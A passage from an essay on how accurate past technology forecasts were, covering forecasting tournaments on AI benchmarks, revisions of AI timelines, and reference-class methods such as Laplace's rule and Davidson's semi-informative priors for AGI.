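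Kott and Perconti turned cautious forecasts into flat statements, dropping conditions such as "if sufficient progress is made", so we can't tell from their results whether forecasters were more confident about the things that came true. They also left out forecasts too vague to score, and did not count technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them, which they regard as a more serious limitation. A planner who prepares for 81 forecast weapons may be defeated by one that nobody forecast. The omission matters even more for unprecedented technologies, because forecasters are most likely to miss those.

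In *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (War on the Rocks), Kott used the result to argue that forecasting should be quantitative and based on history. But he and Perconti had declined to compare the five sources, partly because they thought it unfair to judge a novelist on accuracy. Their data therefore show that forecasts in the 1990s were often right, but not that knowing or using history made them so.

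### What the scorers chose

These collections give very different success rates for forecasts made a long time ahead.

| Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's list of 100 | Up to 33 | Eight judges rated it good on average | About 45% |
| Defense Department sample | 11 or more | Event within 30% of the predicted time span | 14% |
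| Open Philanthropy sample of 435 | 10 or more | The same 30% rule | 35% |
| 81 military forecasts | 20 to 30 | System tested, sold or tried anywhere by 2020 | 76% |

Part of the difference comes from the scoring rules. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that armies would have a certain guided shell by 2020, and one went on sale in 2005. Kott and Perconti would have counted this as entirely true, because the shell existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would have counted it as a failure, because their rule allowed an error of only about seven years in either direction.

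Kott and Perconti's success rate changes with the definition of a correct forecast. It is 81% if a forecast must score at least 0.5, and 73% if it must score above 0.5. It rises to 89% if a forecast only has to point to an area where researchers have made significant advances and are still working. Kahn and Wiener's forecast of cheap missile defence would probably meet that last standard, although Albright's judges considered it one of the worst on the list.

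Muehlhauser knew that the study he had commissioned would share some weaknesses of earlier ones, but he found others once it was finished, which he describes in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*. Mullins had treated every forecast as a guess about when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast correctly described the antennas that NASA's deep-space stations would have in 1985, but she marked it wrong because the stations already had them in 1972. A 1978 forecast said that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would be employed in 1990. The true figure was close, at 58.5%, but the forecast was marked wrong because employment had reached 55% in 1985, just outside the period allowed for a correct forecast. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

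He is almost as doubtful about the other collections. Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. The RAND report predicted reliable weather forecasts by 1988 without saying how accurate a reliable forecast would have to be. Others are precise but can't be checked. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the checkers found no exact count. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, so a 50% success rate could mean that they were wildly overconfident or that they knew how uncertain their forecasts were. Researchers also lack a comparison with what ordinary educated people, or a simple rule, would have predicted at the time, so a list of obvious forecasts looks better than a list of daring ones.

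Muehlhauser also objects that usually nobody planned to check the forecasts, so forecasters had little reason to put accuracy before an exciting story. Researchers didn't assign methods at random, so a method may look good because careful people used it or because they applied it to easy subjects. Forecasters today may also ask different kinds of questions and know more about calibration and base rates than people did in 1967. These objections are strong enough that the success rates above can't serve as base rates for new forecasts. The finding that forecasts about information technology were more accurate than those about other fields is more believable, since it appears in several collections scored by different people.

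### Futurists

Scorers have disagreed even more about individual futurists. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil forecasts technology by extending exponential trends, especially in computing. A page reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation credits him with 115 correct predictions out of 147 and another 12 that were off by a year or two, for a success rate of 86%. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), volunteers who scored his 1999 book found that more than half of its predictions for 2019 were strongly wrong. An earlier assessment of the book's predictions for 2009 had found about as many right as wrong. The software engineer Dan Luu put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%.

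These scorers used different sets of predictions and different rules, so their figures don't all measure the same thing. Still, the volunteers' result suggests that the method worked less well over 20 years than over ten. It also shows a limit to trend extrapolation. Computers did become far cheaper and faster after 1999, but Kurzweil also predicted how people would use them, including that people would rarely use paper books by 2019. He couldn't learn from the trend in computing how much people like paper.

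Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, wanted to score forecasters who hadn't been chosen for being right. He explains on his blog, Cold Takes, that he asked Arb Research, a small forecasting consultancy, to assess the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022) reports that their non-fiction predictions were neither great nor terrible, with Asimov and Clarke right about half the time and Heinlein about 35% of the time. Karnofsky concluded that the record of futurists seems fine, though he acknowledged that there is no clear standard for "fine".

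The three writers were not a perfectly neutral choice. Clarke is famous partly because he proposed in 1945 that satellites in a fixed position above the Earth could relay communications. That is one of the best technology forecasts anyone has made, and it helps explain why people still remember his other predictions.

Luu thought that Karnofsky and Arb had been too generous. He reviewed the predictions of a dozen or so well-known people, most of them professional futurists, and tried to work out what each had relied on. He put the physicist Michio Kaku's accuracy at 3%, and blamed his habit of treating quantum physics, computers and biotechnology as solutions to everything. By Luu's account, several futurists relied on "cocktail party ideas", things a clever person might say about a field they had never worked in.

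Luu found much better judgement in people with deep technical knowledge of the field. He scored the predictions of Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon and Google, as 50% accurate. He was most impressed by internal Microsoft documents in which Bill Gates and other executives discussed where computing was going. Their predictions were too vague about dates to score, but Luu thought the general picture remarkably accurate. He credits the executives' detailed knowledge, their arguments with other knowledgeable people, and their willingness to learn from mistakes.

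This fits the evidence from the spread of nuclear weapons, where specialists beat generalists, but it is much weaker evidence. Microsoft became one of the richest companies in the world, so its executives' opinions were bound to look good in retrospect, and they had the power to make some of their predictions come true. Luu also scored everyone himself, knowing who they were. The economist Bryan Caplan got 100%, but he mostly made very cautious predictions and bet against people whose claims were extreme, so his score is little evidence that he could have picked out the inventions that mattered.

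Luu's results make it less plausible that understanding steam engines and the telegraph can substitute for understanding batteries or computer chips. They don't count against reading history, since someone can have both broad knowledge of past cases and technical knowledge.

### The railway and the space programme

In the early 1960s the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, with money from NASA, was looking for ways to anticipate how space exploration would change society. The MIT historian Bruce Mazlish led a group that tried to do this through a systematic comparison with the American railways, and in 1965 he edited the result, *The Railroad and the Space Program: An Exploration in Historical Analogy*.

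The group was interested in the indirect effects of a huge technical project on business, politics, the economy and the imagination, and did not try to predict when anyone would reach the Moon. Alfred Chandler and Stephen Salsbury, for instance, wrote about railway companies as pioneers of modern management, and the literary scholar Leo Marx wrote about what railways had meant to American writers. Robert Fogel, the economic historian who defended the use of counterfactuals, was the most sceptical about economic effects. He had calculated that without railways American national income in 1890 would have been less than 5% lower, because canals and wagons could have carried much of the freight. If the railways had mattered that little, people had reason to doubt claims that the space programme would transform the economy.

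Mazlish concluded from these studies that a large invention works only as part of a wider system, helps some places and harms others, and has effects that change as it develops. He also argued that no single invention determines a country's economic growth. These lessons are sensible and were a useful corrective to the enthusiasm of the time, but they would fit almost any large technology, and nobody could have used them to estimate the probability of a particular outcome.

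The comparison was also weakest on funding, where it would have been most useful. Railways soon made money from passengers and freight, so investors built more of them, while the space programme depended on what Congress was willing to spend. NASA's share of the federal budget peaked at about 4.4% in 1966, the year after the book appeared, and had fallen to about 1% by 1975. A historian who had compared the programme to polar exploration might have predicted the decline, since governments paid for that too and largely lost interest for decades after explorers had reached the poles.

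For ordinary people, the biggest effects of space technology have come from satellites that carry television, weather data and navigation signals. These move information rather than people or goods, so the telegraph may have been a better analogy than the railway. The first commercial communications satellite also went into orbit in 1965. Kahn and Wiener could forecast satellite television two years later without the telegraph analogy because engineers were already building the equipment. Mazlish's group carefully studied a serious analogy, which produced good questions about the space programme but hardly any forecasts.

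### How often technologies jump ahead

Forecasts based on trends go wrong when progress suddenly speeds up. The research group AI Impacts set out to estimate how often this happens, to judge how likely sudden progress in AI would be. In 2020 it published its findings on 37 technological trends, including the length of bridges, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the explosive power of weapons.

The group measured each jump in years of earlier progress. If the record bridge span had been growing by 5 metres a year and a new bridge beat the expected record by 500 metres, the jump would be 100 years. The group found ten events that clearly caused a jump of more than 100 years in at least one trend, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain. The ten include the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first transatlantic telegraph, the first nuclear weapons and the George Washington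 Bridge, which in 1931 nearly doubled the record for the longest span.

To turn these counts into a base rate, a forecaster also needs to know how many years the trends cover, which varies widely. If they covered a century each on average, ten large jumps in 3,700 years of records would mean a roughly 3% chance that any given trend makes one in the next decade. Counting all 63 events, the chance would be about 16%. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the group found many of its cases by looking for suspected jumps, and nobody had a reason to suggest steady trends.

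Even a rough base rate for large jumps gives a forecaster a reason to keep a small probability for a result far above the trend, though it doesn't show which technology will jump. A technology can also jump on one measure and not on another. The first nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive, but AI Impacts found that they were probably no cheaper at first for the same explosive power. A general who used earlier bombs to forecast the cost of destroying a city in 1945 might therefore have been fairly close.

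## How well did forecasters who rely on past patterns judge AI?

AI Impacts' records suggest that forecasters should keep a small probability for sudden jumps, but they still have to decide how small. Forecasts about AI can be used to check those decisions. Since 2021 several organisations have asked people for numerical forecasts of AI progress, and enough of the questions now have answers to compare superforecasters, who usually start from base rates, with people who work on AI. The organisations didn't choose participants for their knowledge of history or test that knowledge, so the results show how well judging by past patterns worked but provide little direct evidence about the value of reading history.

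### An early contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, arranged a contest on Hypermind, a website that pays its best forecasters, to predict how well AI systems would score on four benchmarks, or standard tests, over the next four years. One of these, MATH, consists of problems from American high-school mathematics competitions. The best system at the time scored about 7%. Forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and about 52% by 2025, and Steinhardt found the 52% forecast surprisingly high. On 30 June 2022 Google announced a model that scored 50.3%.

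| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool AI | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters seem to have made larger errors when they had a shorter record to work from. MATH came out only five months before the contest and MMLU less than a year before, so they had hardly any trend to extend. The two recognition tests were older, and the forecasts for them were off by less than four percentage points. Four benchmarks are too few to prove this, but the pattern fits what the older collections showed about forecasts based on numerical trends.

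### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Google's result came out as a much larger contest was starting. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on threats such as AI, engineered diseases and nuclear war. Participants worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and could win money for accuracy and for persuading others. Few changed their minds, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

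The tournament was mainly about disasters. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Nobody can score those forecasts for decades, so the organisers also asked many questions that would be answered sooner. By mid-2025 they could score 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

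| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. That was enough for an unofficial gold medal, as Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reported. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for this result would earn a two-sided Brier score of 1.91, where lower is better, and the experts' 8.6% would earn 1.67. Always answering 50% earns 0.5, so the experts were also badly wrong, though less so than the superforecasters.

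These four questions provide less evidence than four unrelated questions would, because they all concern language models and the same advances in training raised all four scores. A forecaster who misjudged language models in 2022 would have gotten every question in the table wrong, so the superforecasters may have made one large mistake rather than four separate ones.

### Two climate technologies that disappointed

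The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. With a gap that size, a random member of the better group would beat a random member of the worse one only about 55% of the time. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, who were about as far below the typical participant as someone at the 3rd percentile is below the average.

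The experts' higher expectations helped them on AI but hurt them on climate technology. The table compares median forecasts for 2024 with what happened.

| Technology | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

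On hydrogen, the experts were further off than the superforecasters, and in the opposite direction. Perhaps people who work on a technology expect it to advance quickly, and in 2022 that expectation happened to be right for AI and wrong for hydrogen. If so, the experts' better AI forecasts are weak evidence that they understood why AI would improve. Many people learn from history that new technologies arrive later than their supporters say. Applying that lesson would have improved the hydrogen forecasts but made the AI forecasts worse, so forecasters would also have needed to know when to apply it.

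Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was probably enough to beat the no-change rule but not trend extrapolation. These comparisons cover all 38 questions together, so they don't show that extending a trend would have given the right answers about AI. In Steinhardt's contest, there was hardly any trend in MATH scores to extend.

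The organisers had hoped that accuracy on short-run questions would show whose views on extinction to trust, but the correlations between the two were all close to zero. They also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, which can be scored without waiting for outcomes. People who did this well tended to give lower risk estimates. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another.

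### Base rates or unfamiliarity?

The superforecasters' larger error on AI may have come from relying on base rates that did not suit the subject, or from knowing too little about it. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, raised a similar question about extinction forecasts in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He thought superforecasters might not know enough about the topic, or experts might be biased and see more risk than there is.

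The participants' written reasons allow a partial test. Rose Hadshar's summary of them, produced with the institute, covers the teams' arguments about AI risk and about whether advanced AI would arrive in time to matter. The teams were not explaining their benchmark forecasts, but those who doubted advanced AI was coming soon probably also expected lower AI scores.

People who expected slow progress argued that scaling laws might not hold. These are the regular improvements in AI models that come with more data and computing power. If the improvements stopped, developers would need new breakthroughs. This argument relies on mechanism rather than base rates. But the sceptics also took the outside view, arguing that people have a poor record of forecasting advanced AI. The record is indeed poor. In 1965 the economist Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines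 would be able to do any human work within twenty years.

Those who expected fast progress also appealed to a record, pointing out that recent progress had been faster than predicted. Both records were real, but they supported opposite forecasts. Simon's mistake was about machines that could do everything, so it is little help in predicting next year's score on a school mathematics test. The errors in Steinhardt's contest were about that kind of score, though they covered only one year. If relying on base rates caused the sceptics' error, it was only because they chose the wrong reference class, and someone who knew more about AI would have been better placed to choose.

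One participant wrote under the institute's announcement that making a first forecast on a question about pandemics had taken about 90 minutes, and that reading up takes a long time for someone new to a field. With so many questions, most people can't have spent that long on every one.

Differences in knowledge may not explain all of the gap between the groups. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes the risk of an AI catastrophe unusually seriously. The experts also dropped out at a higher rate, 51% compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. Such people might well have given higher probabilities to rapid progress even if they had known no more about AI than the superforecasters.

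AI specialists underestimated progress too, so more familiarity with AI would not have prevented the whole error. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, though nobody had formally validated the result by late October. By then it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

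Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes how base rates can mislead someone who knows the field. He follows AI closely and expected faster progress than most forecasters did, but his forecasts from early 2025 were still mostly too low. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and he couldn't tell whether this would continue or progress would fall back to its older rate, so he often chose a figure halfway between the two. Someone relying on past patterns would usually do the same, because unusual runs tend to end. The faster progress continued, and Todd writes that his forecasts improved once he stopped making the adjustment.

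He also admits to measuring progress on the wrong scale, a mistake a forecaster could make even while knowing every past score. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in some period, someone who thinks in percentage points will expect a score of 10% to reach 12% over a period of the same length. Todd now thinks the rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to one from 10% to 20%.

### The expert panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers for monthly forecasts. It also collects forecasts from superforecasters and the public. The topics go well beyond benchmarks. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey on the use of AI to develop better AI, and on technology companies' hiring and stock-market value.

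*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts disagreed widely and that most of their forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If the chance were the same every year, it would be about 6% in the first year. AI seems to have done it within a year of the paper's publication, if the September 2026 result holds up. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027.

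Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and has compared its forecasts, and some others, with events up to October 2026.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics problems), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
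| Longest tasks AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The task lengths come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it.

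Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Experts did better but still underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the company heads said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. People closer to the technology were therefore more accurate, which supports the idea that the superforecasters lacked knowledge. But they were also more optimistic, and company heads have commercial reasons to predict rapid progress. If progress had been slow, the company heads' forecasts would have been the least accurate.

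The timing of the comparison also exaggerates how often people were too slow. A forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 is clearly wrong as soon as the score passes 50%, even if that happens a year early, whereas a forecast of 95% can't fail until the deadline, even if the score is stuck at 60%. In October 2026, forecasts that were too low had already failed, while many that were too high were still open. Todd thinks his own forecast that the leading companies' revenue would reach a rate of $225 billion by the end of the year may prove too high.

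Cautious forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate so far. Like most forecasters, Todd did not expect AI to have had large effects on national income or employment by now, and it hasn't.

### One year ahead

People who knew AI well and forecast only a year ahead did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, most recruited by the AI Digest newsletter. The respondents were young and worried about AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly.

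| Question for the end of 2025 | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 equals human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
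| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, though a new OpenAI model made some of them easier to make. The model raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% around the time the survey opened, and the organisers later added its results to the survey. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so the group's general outlook does not seem to explain its success.

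Epoch AI used the reasons that a few dozen respondents wrote down to explain why forecasts were wrong. Some respondents stressed how hard the hacking test was and did not extrapolate from its past scores. Others thought companies would be reluctant to report a high score because it would suggest that their models were dangerous. Both groups would have done better by simply extrapolating.

Some people used past benchmarks to forecast scores on a test of fixing software bugs. Scores on earlier tests had often risen quickly once they reached the steep part of the curve, so they expected this one to approach 90%, which they thought was the highest score a flawed test would allow. This was a sensible use of a reference class, but progress was slower than they forecast. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple each year, in line with the recent past. The survey's starting figure was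 several months out of date, but even tripling the corrected figure of about $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew by about 4.8 times.

The respondents therefore did best when they extended a run of past scores by one year. They did worst where growth sped up and on public concern. They had little data on public concern and overestimated how much other people would worry about their subject.

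### Forecasts that were too fast

Forecasts of rapid AI progress have failed too. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had found one argument for such progress fairly convincing. Companies were about to train much larger models and scale up reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding success. He thought this could produce systems that completed eight-hour programming tasks half the time by August 2025. That month, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported that companies had done both things without a very large jump in progress. The length of task that AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically. The changes had sped up progress, but by less than he expected.

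*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a widely read scenario from April 2025, also overestimated the speed of AI progress. It described AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superhuman during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, and his colleagues based the scenario on trend extrapolation, war games, expert advice and their own experience. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, although their median dates were later.

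Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had described. By July they had raised this to 75%, and Todd gives a range of 70% to 90%. They had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best system reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario. The writers graded themselves, but they published their predictions and the outcomes in a spreadsheet so that others could check them. Even with progress at 65% or 75% of the predicted pace, the scenario was closer than most forecasts on Todd's list.

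Some famous AI predictions have failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 11 predictions by September 2026 and marked four as missed. The misses include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's view in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. The website picks the most prominent predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general, just as a few famous successes are weak evidence about historians. Since Hinton's forecast, AI has become good at reading scans, but radiologists do other work too, and hospitals have been slow to hand over decisions. Someone who had studied how hospitals took up earlier machines might have doubted his forecast without knowing anything about neural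 networks.

### The revisions of 2026

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, has kept publishing new dates. After the scenario appeared, the forecaster Eli Lifland moved his median date for AI that surpasses top experts from 2031 to about 2035, then began to move it earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a system good enough that an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

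He changed two assumptions, one by extending a trend and the other based on his impression of a single product. He had assumed that the length of task AI could handle was doubling every five and a half months, but new data from METR suggested it was doubling every four. He had also thought that an automated coder would need to handle tasks that take a person three years, and he lowered this to one year after seeing what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do. If AI could handle one-hour tasks today, reaching three years of work, about 6,000 hours, would take roughly 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the slower rate. Reaching one year of work would take 11 doublings, or 44 months at the faster rate. The project's real model is more complicated, but the example shows how two reasonable adjustments can move a date by two years.

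In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast dates had barely changed. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved the dates sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. With such a system, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers working without it. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

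Their main reason was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, so that a year's worth of progress now takes about seven months. Their model already included this mechanism, but even its most aggressive version in August gave less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. Even people who expected AI to accelerate AI research were surprised by how soon it happened.

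The new dates depend heavily on one estimate, and METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. The group checked its conclusion by other methods. Extending recent trends in a straight line gave dates from mid to late 2027, while extending Anthropic employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. A version of the model that keeps only the simulated futures matching METR's figure gave February 2027. These methods extend measurements of AI or model how AI speeds up AI research, and none uses an earlier technology as a guide.

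Other people were revising their expectations that month too, and some experts said superintelligent AI might arrive as early as 2027, according to Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks earlier dates are right but some people have gone too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also argues that many people were correcting an earlier failure to take the companies' statements seriously, and should have done so months before. If he is right, their new dates are based as much on old evidence they had discounted as on anything that happened in November.

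## Which past cases should AI be compared with?

The AI Futures Project can forecast the next year or two by extending recent measurements of AI. People have few such measurements to help them judge what AI will do to the economy or whether it could kill everyone, so they turn to earlier cases. They disagree about which ones to use, and each leads to a different forecast. Electricity took decades to change factories, the atomic bomb changed war in a single summer, and many warnings about new machines came to nothing.

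### One case, many classes

Any case belongs to many groups, or reference classes, with different base rates, and the data alone can't show which one to use. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. For example, Welshmen, beekeepers and smokers each have their own death rate, and the records alone can't show which rate applies to a 60-year-old Welsh beekeeper who smokes. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every major account of probability faces this problem, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief, though people often treat it as a difficulty only for those who define probability as a frequency.

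The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That is good advice for the beekeeper, because insurers have figures for 60-year-old smokers. The narrowest class that contains AI is AI itself, a single case whose outcome nobody knows yet. Insurers also have the advantage of making many predictions at once. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) argues that statistical methods can then reduce the problem of choosing a class, but can't solve it for a single case.

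Suppose a forecaster avoids comparisons altogether and uses only AI's own record. Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since 1956, when the field began with a workshop at Dartmouth College, and 70 years later they haven't done it. Laplace's rule, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated with the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, turns this record into a probability. It treats each year as a try with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes at the start that every value of that chance is equally likely. After n failures, the chance of at least one success in the next m tries is

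1 − (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

For the next ten years this gives 1 − 71/81, or about 12%. But the forecaster still has to decide what counts as a try and when to start counting. The table shows how much those choices change the estimate. The counts for computing power are only illustrative.

| What counts as a try | Tries so far | Tries in the next ten years | Chance of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
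| Each year since 1650, when philosophers began to treat reasoning as a system of symbols | 376 | 10 | 3% |
| Each year since 1956 | 70 | 10 | 12% |
| Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train AI | 12 | 3 | 19% |
| Each year since 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests | 14 | 10 | 40% |

All four rows apply the same rule to the same fact, that nobody has succeeded yet. Even a forecaster who wanted to avoid choosing a reference class has chosen one.

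### Davidson's forecast

The most careful attempt to repair this method is Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). Davidson was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, and Hájek was among the academics who reviewed the report. Davidson forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as any person and at no greater cost.

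Laplace's rule gives the very first try a 50% chance. A forecaster who used it in 1956 would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years, or 99% if she had counted months instead of years. Anyone who knew how long ambitious research usually takes would have rejected both figures. Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a lower first-year chance taken from past cases. If that chance is 1 in N, the chance of success in the next m years after n failures becomes

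m/(N − 1 + n + m).

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. Based on four reference classes, Davidson preferred a first-year chance of 1 in 300, which would make the chance of AGI in the next ten years 10/379, or 2.6%, instead of the 12% that Laplace's rule gives.

| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | 1 in 300 (cautious) or 1 in 50 (optimistic) | Most informative |
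| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat informative |
| Major technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100, or below 1 in 300 | Weakly informative |
| Famous mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least informative |

He had the best data on mathematical conjectures, but he trusted that class least because proving a conjecture may have little in common with building AGI. Those data are also out of date, because they describe how fast people settled conjectures, and by the autumn of 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. For the class he trusted most, he had only 11 examples, with a median of 75 years to completion, and he had drawn them from fields known for their successes.

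Davidson then counted tries in three ways. Counting years gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, counting years of work by AI researchers gave 8%, and counting increases in computing power gave 15%. The last two figures are higher because he expected the number of researchers and computing power to grow quickly, so that each year would include more tries. Overall, he forecast an 8% chance by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Plausible inputs gave anything from 1% to 18% for 2036.

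Some people doubt that AI research has anything like a first try. One reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the model, thought the idea made so little sense that the method was useless. Davidson had already responded to this kind of objection by arguing that another mathematical framework would give similar answers because the inputs determine the result. That seems right, but it also means the forecast is no more reliable than his judgement of the four classes.

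Nobody can score the forecast before 2036. The 8% forecast will get a two-sided Brier score of 1.69 if AGI arrives by then and 0.01 if it doesn't. Most people who follow AI closely now give much higher chances, though some remain doubtful. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who studies risks to humanity, told Wiblin in July 2026 that AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI was to human abilities, and offered the result as a starting point for people to adjust. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI, but today it probably makes them too low. He has since turned to other questions. In a September 2026 article listed on Forethought's *Tom Davidson* page, he argues that a shortage of data will slow but not prevent an intelligence explosion, meaning a rapid rise in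 AI's abilities as AI improves itself.

### Electricity and the internet

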